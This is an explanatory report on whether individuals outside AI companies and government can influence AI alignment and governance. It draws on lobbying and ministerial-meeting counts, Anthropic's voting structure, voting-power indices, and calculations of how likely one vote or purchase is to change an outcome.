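# Whether Individuals Can Influence AI Alignment and Governance

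## What is claimed, and what would count as influence

Public influence over artificial intelligence (AI) is the effect that people outside the leading AI companies and the top of government have on how the technology turns out. It includes influence over both alignment and governance. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals, and keep to the limits, that its developers or the public intend. AI governance is the laws, company rules, agreements and institutions that decide how people build and use AI. Much alignment work requires access to a company's models, while legislatures, courts, town councils and customers also shape governance, so outsiders may have quite different chances of influencing the two.

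The most important companies here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Complaints about their power were common in late 2026. The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way* reported that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, told a summit in Geneva that "a handful of men" control much of the world's AI computing power, with virtually no participation by anyone else. A month earlier, Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that executives and officials were deciding AI governance in backroom meetings, without political accountability.

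### Three claims in one complaint

Statements of this sort can express three different claims. The no-effect claim is that most people have no effect on AI's course. The inequality claim is that a few people have vastly more influence than the rest. The futility claim is that one person's expected effect is too small to justify the effort. Türk's speech supports only the inequality claim. He also expected people to challenge unchecked power eventually, which is hard to reconcile with the no-effect claim.

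The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn mixes these claims in a passage that prompted *How can average people contribute to AI safety*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. In his scenario for the late 2020s, only AI company employees and some people in government and the military have influence over AI's trajectory, while most others feel like "bystanders to their own fate". He adds that AI changes so many things at once that large shifts in public feeling produce little targeted political action. That would explain why people fail to use their influence, but it would not show that they have none. The passage is also a forecast, so it is not evidence about the present.

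The post accepts that in many fields, including scientific research, a few contributors have far more impact than the average one, but it rejects the rest of the argument. That gap is relative, and the average contributor's absolute impact could still be large where the problem is important and few people work on it.

Unequal influence does not by itself show that individuals have no effect. A minister may have ten thousand times the influence of a voter whether the voter's influence is negligible or considerable. Whether an action is worthwhile depends on the chance that it changes something, the value of the change, and the effort and money it takes, not on the minister's influence. Inequality would establish the no-effect claim only if it were total, so that those at the top could ignore or reverse whatever others did without consequences for themselves. Executives who must recruit staff,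 find sites for data centres and obey statutes cannot do that.

The post does not establish that the average person's impact is in fact large. Its "average people" are typical LessWrong readers, who already worry about advanced AI and can follow the research. It places the median member of the population in a separate group, with limited awareness of the technology and ability to affect it.

The boldest case against the no-effect claim comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that advises people on using their careers to do good. In a November 2026 article Rob Wiblin, one of its podcast hosts, conceded that each person's effect is modest but held that the general public's combined effect could be enormous, "probably even larger than that of the AI companies". His argument has several steps:

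- Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast.
- What the issue lacks is salience, meaning how much it matters to people relative to other issues, as distinct from which side they take.
- Politicians fear public opinion, and they especially fear blame for a disaster that somebody warned them about.
- The US government could stop a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if that were truly its top priority. Only a few thousand experts have the know-how, and the work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines that come from a handful of factories and sit in buildings at known locations.

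The last of the four steps, what a government could do, is the most concrete. The argument depends mainly on the earlier steps, from opinion to salience and from salience to policy. Wiblin himself says that AI would have to become the country's first, second or third priority, and that it is not there yet. His comparison with the companies therefore describes power the public could have if that changed.

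A large combined effect does not refute the futility claim either. A million letters may change a law even if it would have changed without any one of them. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the worry to "a lone person with no important connections or power" and answers that we are not alone and not powerless. That answer is about the group, but the worry was about one member of it. Wiblin gives a better answer by describing two testable ways in which one action might have the effect of several. People take cues from those they trust, and a legislator's office may treat one personal letter as a sign of other worried constituents who never wrote.

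### The claim that nobody steers

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a more radical version of the no-effect claim in *The future of AI is already written*, on which the executives have no real influence either. They compare humanity to a "roaring stream" flowing into a valley, whereas others compare it to a ship's captain. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue first that inventions arrive once their prerequisites are in place. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working an ocean apart, independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Their second argument is that attempts to prevent a technology's development fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They consider nuclear weapons a better test of this than civil nuclear power, which is easier to give up because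 other fuels can replace it.

If this is right, the usual complaint about a handful of men is wrong, because those men are carried along like everyone else. But the evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Simultaneous discovery shows that neither Hall nor Héroult was pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been much the same had either man been absent. It doesn't show what a legislature can require of aluminium producers. Barnett and colleagues also allow that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which concedes a great deal to anyone who wants more time for safety research or better rules.

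*Human agency at stake*, a reply on LessWrong, takes that middle ground, arguing that the broad technological path may be beyond control but that people still choose where, how fast and for whose benefit they deploy a technology. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, denies that the path is fixed. He points to the subsidies that sustained renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and argues that a company certain an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit people to bring it about. The Mechanize essay does end by inviting software engineers to apply, but Wiblin is also recruiting, for the opposite cause, and neither side's motive settles the question.

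### What counts as influence

In this report, influence means counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if one person had not acted. This is a stricter test than "making a difference" in the everyday sense. A campaigner has only a small counterfactual effect if someone equally good would have taken their place, even if the campaign wins. But a person can have influence without deciding an outcome alone, for example by bringing a rule forward by a year or raising the chance that it passes.

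Taking part in a decision does not by itself give a person influence over it. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, distinguishes being free to choose from having influence. She could choose which stories to read on a screen without knowing why those stories had appeared there. Consultation can have the same defect. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project once had about 1,000 Americans help revise the written principles for Claude. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's chief executive, objects that the companies alone decide whether and how to use such input, and that they ask people how to adjust the AI but never whether to build it. On the counterfactual test, the exercise gave its participants influence only to the extent that their participation changed the model.

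Ordinary people can also affect AI in harmful ways, so evidence that they have an effect does not by itself show that they improve it. The LessWrong post recommends helping to test models for dangerous capabilities and donating to safety projects. One commenter answered that some of this work might intensify the race between companies. That concern is compatible with the author's reply that avoiding every action with any risk of harm would lead to inaction and leave decisions to less careful people.

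Whether people believe they can have influence affects whether they do. Researchers use the term "efficacy belief" for a person's belief that acting, alone or with others, will have an effect. *Prophets of Inevitability*, an MIT Technology Review column that predates the current debate, warned that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology would give up if they thought the outcome inevitable, and that their absence would help make it so. The claim that individuals have no effect could therefore become truer as more people accept it. It could also become true with time. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, suggests that 2027 could be the last year when anyone except the top executives of the top AI companies can make a difference.

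### How much a society steers, and who does the steering

A person may lack influence because somebody else has it, or because nobody does. Civilisational agency is a society's capacity to choose its own direction, and its distribution is how widely people share that capacity. The two can vary separately. A dictatorship with good forecasts and firm control might have a great deal of agency, all of it held by one man, while a loose collection of democracies might give everybody a vote and still drift into outcomes that none of them wanted.

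*Are We Losing Control?* questions the "we" in its title, calling it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. It compares steering technology to driving a car while the map changes with every turn. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, is more hopeful about the future. On his account, an autonomous agent controls its actions through rational reflection and its own choices. Humanity has institutions that reflect, but they lack enough control over what states do together, and he judges that humanity "does not currently have much" autonomy. Treaties such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, show that global coordination sometimes works. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, likewise argues against Mechanize that humanity is not a very coordinated agent today, but that how agency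 works at large scales can change.

Sandberg also disputes the theory that history follows general laws regardless of what individuals intend. In that theory, people are like molecules in a gas, whose collisions average out into a steady pressure. Physicists call this scale separation, because the large pattern does not depend on the small details. Sandberg replies that some systems lack it. An earthquake probably begins when a single grain of crystal slips and moves its neighbours, and the cascade can grow until the ground shakes. Ideas may spread through a society in a similar way. He adds, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. His historical example is the 1944 conference that founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose outcome depended on particular people and some chance events.

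This shows that individuals can sometimes matter. It is much weaker evidence that a person with no special position can, because the delegates of 1944 had governments behind them and most grains that slip cause no earthquake. Sandberg's account of how societies came to protect the environment is closer to the ordinary case. Scientists noticed risks, activists and intellectuals brought them into public debate, and organisations then turned the concern into laws and treaties. Many people contributed, but their concern had to pass through institutions before it changed policy.

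The distinction affects what a person should try to do. If a few people control the direction of AI, the remedy is to widen their number or make them answerable. If nobody controls it, a larger share of the control would achieve little, and the useful work is building the agreements and institutions that would make control possible. AI in 2026 presents both problems, as company heads make large decisions under pressure from rivals they do not control.

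### Where people make the decisions

"The course of AI" depends on at least six kinds of decision, and outsiders have a different way to influence each. Companies decide how to train their models, including what the models learn from, which behaviour is rewarded and what written principles they are given. Companies also largely control release decisions. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the accord signed by the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House in September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports. Laws are made by legislatures that voters choose, but passing them can be hard. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a US bill normally needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic used by a minority, and two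 thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes it. Courts decide what the laws require and whether officials may enforce them. Local authorities grant or refuse building permits for data centres, and residents can speak to them directly. Purchasing decisions are the most widely spread. Daly mentions schools, employers and public agencies, as well as the teacher who decides whether a tool belongs in the classroom.

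Influence in one place may not extend to another. A teacher who keeps a chatbot out of a classroom changes how thirty children use AI, but probably not how the chatbot's developer trains its next model. A refused permit may delay a data centre or move it to the next county. Pressure in one place does sometimes have effects elsewhere. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to objections from their own staff, investigative journalism and public outrage, partly because they fear losing the people they need to hire.

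The list of routes to influence can also shrink. In the same article, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would have let the government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The draft would also have taken away the states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A Californian with some influence over state law would have lost that route even if nobody's opinions had changed.

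### What each kind of evidence can show

Counting who holds decision rights measures formal authority, so it is relevant to the inequality claim, but it leaves out what those people fear or need from others. Theory can identify the conditions under which a small contribution has a worthwhile expected effect, but other evidence is needed to establish whether those conditions hold. Comparing public opinion with policy can show whether laws tend to follow what the public wants. It is weak evidence that opinion causes policy, because a single alarming event may influence voters and legislators at once.

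Field experiments provide stronger evidence of causation. They randomly assign a real action, such as a call to a legislator, and measure real behaviour afterwards. But they usually measure a narrow, immediate outcome, like one vote on one bill, and the bill may have nothing to do with AI. Elections and campaigns over AI are directly relevant and have real stakes, but each happens only once and its outcome has many causes. The best available method for studying them is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by checking each step that should have left evidence. For example, if a campaign changed a senator's mind, meetings, drafts or statements should show the change in the right order.

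Trials of public input into models are the most direct evidence on whether individuals can influence alignment. They can show that outsiders' views change how a model behaves, but not that a company would accept the change if it cost money. Only the history of earlier technologies covers the decades over which influence takes effect. However, a writer can nearly always find one technology that the public restrained and another that it did not, so the choice of examples can decide the conclusion. AI may also be moving faster than any of those technologies did.

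## How unequally influence over AI is shared

### The people who build and study the models

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. Lists of the leading developers usually include about ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, followed by DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others in China. Wiblin's figure of a few thousand people able to build such models is a rough estimate. If there are 3,000, that is about one person in 2.7 million worldwide.

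The AI safety field is smaller still. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked in it full time in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research and 500 did governance and other non-technical work. He listed the organisations in the field and estimated the staff of each, which tends to miss academics and officials who do similar work elsewhere. Even if the field is twice as large as he estimated, one newcomer would be a noticeable addition, unlike one more voter or customer.

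### Lobbyists in Washington

*Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 AI lobbyists in Washington in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the disclosure forms that lobbyists file with the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and counted everyone who reported such work at least once that year. The same method gives 1,332 people for 2022, or 11%.

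The count overstates effort, because a single mention in a year is enough to be counted and the same people also lobby on other subjects. It also misses some lobbying, such as that of a company that wrote "energy infrastructure" on its form while seeking help with a data centre.

Tanglis and O'Grady also counted pairings of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82%, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the other 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

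Some other published totals look similar but measure different things. Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying* reported an analysis by OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, which found 774 organisations and more than 3,500 reports mentioning AI in 2025. The second figure counts forms rather than lobbyists. By the count of individuals in Public Citizen's newer report, AI lobbyists increased by about 62% in two years, from 2,210 in 2023. The group's 2024 report, *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*, gave a figure of more than 3,400 lobbyists for 2023, which would mean that growth had almost stopped by 2025. That figure was probably a count of pairings, since the newer report has 3,555 pairings for 2023.

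Spending on AI lobbying is harder to total. A Bloomberg Government analysis, cited in Holland & Knight's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), found that lobbying firms took in almost $92 million from work on AI issues in the first three quarters of 2025.

Tanglis and O'Grady's figures show that congressional offices hear about AI from companies far more often than from anyone else. They don't establish the pair's conclusion that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, since Congress might have passed nothing anyway. The corporate lobbyists also don't all want the same thing. Software and services companies account for less than a third of them, and the 30 largest clients include Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association, which hope to profit from AI but also buy it or compete with it.

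### Meetings with British ministers

In Britain the most detailed figures cover data centres rather than AI as a whole. They come from *Zoned Out*, a report that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption published on 27 October 2026. The group sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies, according to UA.News' *UK government held 137 business meetings on data centres*, whose headline confuses the number of businesses with the number of meetings. The blogger europeanpowell, in *Zoned by the Applicants*, who advised on the report, sets out its main results for July 2024 to June 2026:

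- Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations in ministers' meetings on data centres. Ministers met 137 of them, some more than once.
- Academics made up 3%, and there was one meeting with a trade union.
- Ministers met two community groups, in both cases after the government had decided to designate their areas as "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get faster planning and help with energy.
- No environmental group met a minister or either of the two top grades of civil servant.

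These proportions are lopsided but normal for British government. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that businesses made up 82.6% of those who met ministers and officials in six departments, on all subjects. The two studies cover different departments and periods, so the small gap between their figures means little. Together they suggest that AI companies benefit from an old inequality of access that AI did not create.

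Part of the complaint about timing is also weaker than it looks. europeanpowell notes that research institutes and the Trades Union Congress met ministers on 9 January 2025, two working days before the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. But the technology department's register of meetings, DSIT (2025), lists meetings about the plan with Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on 6 January, only three days earlier. The evidence is stronger for a later policy paper on growth zones. In the three months before its publication in November 2025, all 30 outside parties that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses.

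The leading developers meet senior ministers often. Anthropic's chief executive or its policy chief met Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, in each of the first three months of 2025, according to released documents reported in Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025). On one day that February, Kyle also met the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024, though not all of them concerned AI.

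A count of business meetings can hide disagreement between businesses. In October 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, met Universal Music about AI and copyright, and the data-centre operator CoreWeave about infrastructure, according to DSIT (2026). The two companies are unlikely to ask for the same AI policy.

Official registers also leave out political advisers, who don't have to declare their meetings. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reported that the prime minister's business adviser met six large technology companies over a year, and that confirming this took 12 months of information requests. Anyone can send such a request to a British public body for free, and it is one of the few tools in this area that work the same way for private citizens and campaign groups. The Cabinet Office, however, refused a request for all of Chandra's outside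 meetings as "vexatious".

Individuals can respond to a written consultation more easily than they can get a meeting with a minister. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that when the Australian government asked for comments on AI, individuals sent 161 responses, 36% of the total, while firms sent 106. There were fewer than 500 responses, so each was a visible part of the record. According to the paper's subtitle, however, policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns, so a response gets a hearing at most.

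### Who can formally decide

A company's board appoints and dismisses its chief executive, and shareholders normally elect the board. At several frontier developers, a few people control that election. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. A non-profit foundation has appointed the board of OpenAI's business since a reorganisation in October 2025.

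Legislatures can overrule any of these people, and regulators have only the powers that legislation gives them. Because of the filibuster, a US federal law usually needs 60 senators as well as 218 of the 435 representatives and the president's signature, so 279 people can pass one. Only 41 senators are needed to block most bills. This is an obstacle to new AI rules, but it would equally protect good rules from repeal.

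Anthropic's stock market listing gave the public its first chance to buy votes in that company. Trading on the Nasdaq exchange began on 19 November 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, and the offer price was $83 a share, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, of which it offered the public only one, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe what each class can do:

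| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share; 49.9% of the vote on general matters for the whole class |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
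| N | Mainly business partners | No general voting rights |

Ordinary shareholders therefore gained a vote on general matters, including electing the minority of directors not chosen by the trust, but they cannot outvote the founders. Financial Express' companion *Anthropic IPO* article gives the founders' holdings in both shares and percentages, which imply about 7.5 billion Class A shares. One share bought for $83 thus carries about one fifteen-billionth of the vote. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure will limit the influence of institutional and retail investors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

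The trust is an indirect check on Anthropic's chief executive. Its trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, cannot dismiss him, but they can replace most of the directors, who can dismiss him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

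Anthropic's stock market listing gave the public more information about the company than control over it. A listed company must publish its audited accounts, its main risks and who votes on what, and people can read these without owning a share. Journalists, legislators and campaigners now have figures that Anthropic could previously keep private.

### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

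A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to that member's power. In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a better measure, the Banzhaf index. It is a count of how often each member is decisive across all coalitions, which are the possible groups of members who might vote the same way. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if it would lose without them.

Suppose that three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and that a motion needs 51 to pass. No member can pass it alone, which leaves four coalitions to check:

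| Coalition | Total votes | Result | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Passes | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Passes | Both |
| 49 and 1 | 50 | Fails | None |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Passes | Only the member with 50 |

The member with 50 votes is decisive three times, and the other two are decisive once each. Dividing by the total of five gives 60% of the power to the largest member and 20% to each of the others. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote have equal power because the largest member can win with either one.

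The index can also show that a member with many votes has no power at all. In the 1960s the county board of Nassau, in New York State, had members with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and needed 58 to pass a motion. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a motion, and no coalition could pass one without two of them, so the member with 21 votes was never decisive.

If a simple majority is enough to win, Anthropic's founders win every general vote in which they use their 50.1% as a block. The index therefore gives their share all the power and the other 49.9%, including the public shareholders' votes, none. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the block. If a simple majority of the seven decides, a founder is decisive when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways they can vote. Each founder individually has only 1.6% of the company's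 votes through ordinary shares, so a founder's power over general votes comes from belonging to the group.

The index is also limited because it treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies vote together more often than enemies do, and because it considers only votes. Suppliers can influence a company without having any votes. On 20 November 2026 the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, and Zinner points out that Broadcom already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and had offered financing to help pay for it. Such a supplier may have more influence over Anthropic's plans than any number of votes would give it. Staff can also have influence without votes. OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

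### Whether the person at the top matters

If a few people hold most of the formal power, it matters whether outcomes depend on who they are. Barnett and colleagues think technology would follow much the same course under anyone. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether economic growth similarly depends on who leads a country. This is hard to tell from growth before and after ordinary changes of leader, because a failing economy often causes the change. So they studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of those deaths has little to do with the economy.

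"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares countries' average economic growth in the years before and after a national leader died in office of natural causes or in an accident. It covers the 57 such deaths since the Second World War with usable data. If leaders made no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than at other times. It changed considerably more, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The paper estimates that a leader one standard deviation better or worse than another changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where leaders faced few constraints, and there was no clear effect in democracies.

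Similar evidence exists for companies. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied Danish companies whose chief executives spent time in hospital. Profits and investment fell while the chief executive was away, but not when other senior managers were away. The effects were larger in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled people, and frontier developers fit both descriptions.

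Both studies support the claim that influence is unequal, since they find that one person had effects hardly anyone else could have had. They are also evidence against the idea that nobody steers technological development. But neither study measured safety or the direction of a technology, so Barnett and colleagues could accept both results and still expect the same inventions to be made.

Jones and Olken's comparison of governments is more relevant to people who aren't leaders. A leader's identity had the largest effect where few others could refuse, and no clear effect where parliaments, courts and voters could. This doesn't prove that constraints caused the difference, because democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, and the 57 leaders' deaths make a small sample once divided by type of government. But it fits the simplest explanation, that people who can only say no still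 reduce how much depends on the person in charge. A founder who can't be outvoted is closer to an unconstrained leader inside the company than outside it, where laws, courts and customers still limit what the founder can do.

### Deciding, and stopping or replacing those who decide

By these counts, few people can decide what a frontier developer builds, but many can block or delay what it needs, or inform or replace the people who regulate it. These actions have little effect at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

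In September 2025, for example, the government announced that the growth zone in the North East of England was set to attract up to £20 billion of investment. According to europeanpowell, ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months earlier, and no others were planned. A resident who objected to the announcement was too late to affect those ten. Councils in England normally publish planning applications and invite comments before deciding them, so a resident who checks the council's list can object to a new application before it is approved.

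## What one contribution can change in theory

A resident who objects to a data centre before the council decides has acted in time, but thousands of other people may also have a view. One such contribution is often almost certain to change nothing. The futility claim is that it therefore isn't worth making, but that depends on how small the chance of changing the outcome is and how much is at stake. Both are easiest to work out for a vote.

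### One vote in a town

Suppose a town votes on whether to allow a data centre, and the proposal fails if there is a tie. One resident is deciding whether to vote, and 10,000 other people vote. The resident's yes vote changes the outcome only if the others split 5,000 to 5,000.

Nobody knows beforehand what share of the others will vote yes. A probability density f describes how likely different shares are, and it is higher near the likelier ones. With N voters, the possible shares are 1/N apart, so the chance of any particular share is about the height of f at that share divided by N. The chance of a tie is therefore about f(0.5)/N. *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (Chamberlain and Rothschild, 1981) derives a result of this kind for large electorates.

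Polls in the town suggest that 55% will vote yes, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which means that the true share has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 50% and 60%. If p follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then:

f(0.5) = 1/(0.05 × √(2π)) × e^(−½ × ((0.5 − 0.55)/0.05)²) ≈ 7.98 × 0.607 ≈ 4.84

Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.00048, or about 1 in 2,000.

The answer is very different if the resident treats p as known. Suppose each of the 10,000 voters has a chance of exactly 55% of voting yes, independently of the rest. The yes total will be close to 5,500, with a standard deviation of only about 50 votes, because random differences between voters mostly cancel out. A tie, at 5,000 votes, is therefore ten standard deviations away, compared with only one in the earlier calculation, where the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, or 500 votes.

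| Assumption about the 10,000 voters | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | About 1 in 125 |
| The yes share is uncertain, around 55% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Each has a known 55% chance of voting yes | About 1 in 10²⁴ |

The tiny figure comes from assuming we know exactly how voters lean, which nobody does. A late scandal can shift many voters in the same direction, and a poll can miss a whole group of them. The resulting forecast errors don't cancel out, however many people vote.

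The coin-toss figure is wrong in the other direction. The Banzhaf index rests on the same assumption, since it treats every coalition as equally likely. In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) note that in an election with a million voters, that assumption would usually produce margins of around a tenth of a percentage point, far narrower than real ones. They also report that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century ended in a tie, although the margin was under 1,000 votes in about 500 of them. The absence of ties is unsurprising, because if those 500 results were spread evenly between a 1,000-vote loss and a 1,000-vote win, the expected number of ties would be only 0.25.

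Close elections usually lead to recounts, but Gelman and colleagues note that this hardly changes the chance that one vote alters the outcome. Suppose that recounts and lawsuits turn any result within 100 votes either way into a lottery, in which each extra vote slightly improves a candidate's chance of winning. One vote then shifts that chance by only about 1 in 200, but it does so at about 200 different margins instead of one, so the overall chance of changing the outcome is the same.

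The philosopher Toby Ord found a way to calculate a minimum chance of casting the deciding vote without a detailed model. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses it in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Ord assumes only that f has a single peak. If the peak is above 0.5, f is never higher between 0 and 0.5 than it is at 0.5. The underdog's chance of winning is the area under f from 0 to 0.5, so it is at most 0.5 × f(0.5). The chance of casting the deciding vote is therefore at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by N. In the town, the no side has a 16% chance of winning, so the minimum is about 1 in 31,500.

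One vote is much less likely to matter where the result is almost certain. Gelman's example is California in a presidential election, where 15 to 20 million people vote but the chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million. Voters elsewhere have better odds. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls from a week before the 2008 election to estimate the chance that a voter's state would be tied and decide the national result. It was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

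Such chances can still be worth taking, because the stakes grow with the electorate. Suppose the better result in the town is worth an average of £100 to each of 10,000 residents, or £1 million in total. A 1 in 2,000 chance of £1 million is worth about £500. In a town ten times the size, the chance would be a tenth as large and the total value ten times as large, so a vote would still be worth £500. Ord concludes that voting in an open race does enough good to justify the trouble if the better result benefits the average citizen by more than that trouble. The philosopher Zach Barnett (not the Barnett of the Mechanize essay) is slightly more cautious in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. He requires the average benefit to be at least twice the trouble to the voter, and a sufficient chance of casting the deciding vote.

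### When nobody knows how many are enough

Outside elections, rules rarely set the threshold, which is the number of contributions at which an outcome changes. A legislator might reconsider a bill after 50 calls or after 5,000. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore a small chance of affecting a very large number of people. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan developed this into a general argument about thresholds.

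Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and each order leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens. Since 1/25 × 25 = 1, the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken killed, even though most purchases change nothing. The expected effect is the same for any crate size, because one purchase is proportionally less likely to trigger a larger order.

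Whether one purchase makes a difference depends on the final total, not on the customer's place in the queue. Suppose a butcher orders one crate for every 25 chickens sold. If 67 people each buy a chicken, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home, including the person who bought the 50th. A purchase changes the order only when the total is an exact multiple of 25, and in that case every purchase does. Likewise, if a petition needs 1,000 signatures and gets exactly 1,000, every signature was necessary, including the first.

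Suppose a legislator will ask for a hearing on AI safety if enough constituents call. A caller thinks the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, and that 300 other people will call. One more call changes the outcome only if exactly 301 are needed, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. The 300 other calls together have a 30% chance of being enough, an average of 1 in 1,000 each, so the extra call has exactly the average effect.

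Better information can reduce that chance to zero. Kagan imagines a customer who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken, so a 67th purchase will not trigger an order. Petitions to the UK Parliament come close to this because the count and the thresholds are public. A petition gets a government response at 10,000 signatures and is considered for a debate at 100,000. If a petition has 3,000 signatures on its last day, one more will not trigger either.

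A person's effect also differs from their share of what a group achieves. Kagan uses Parfit's example of five people who together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. Dividing the credit equally gives each person five lives. But if one of the five could have saved somebody else instead, one fewer life was saved because that person stayed with the group. A volunteer in a campaign that already has plenty of helpers may be in the same position.

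### Whether real systems absorb small contributions

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know too much for Kagan's calculation to work. He imagines Richard, who sells paper T-shirts online. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but sales will almost certainly never reach it. Even if sales varied around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people would buy a shirt would be about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of buying one would be less than a ten-millionth of an extra shirt.

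Budolfson calls this kind of slack a buffer, and he finds buffers throughout real supply chains. Shops sell out-of-date meat to dog-food makers, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budgets allow, even if the price moves by a cent. A buffer reduces the effect of one purchase, just as a candidate's safe lead reduces the effect of one vote. Political offices have buffers too. An assistant may report only that "a lot of people" called, and a party leader's instructions may outweigh any likely number of letters.

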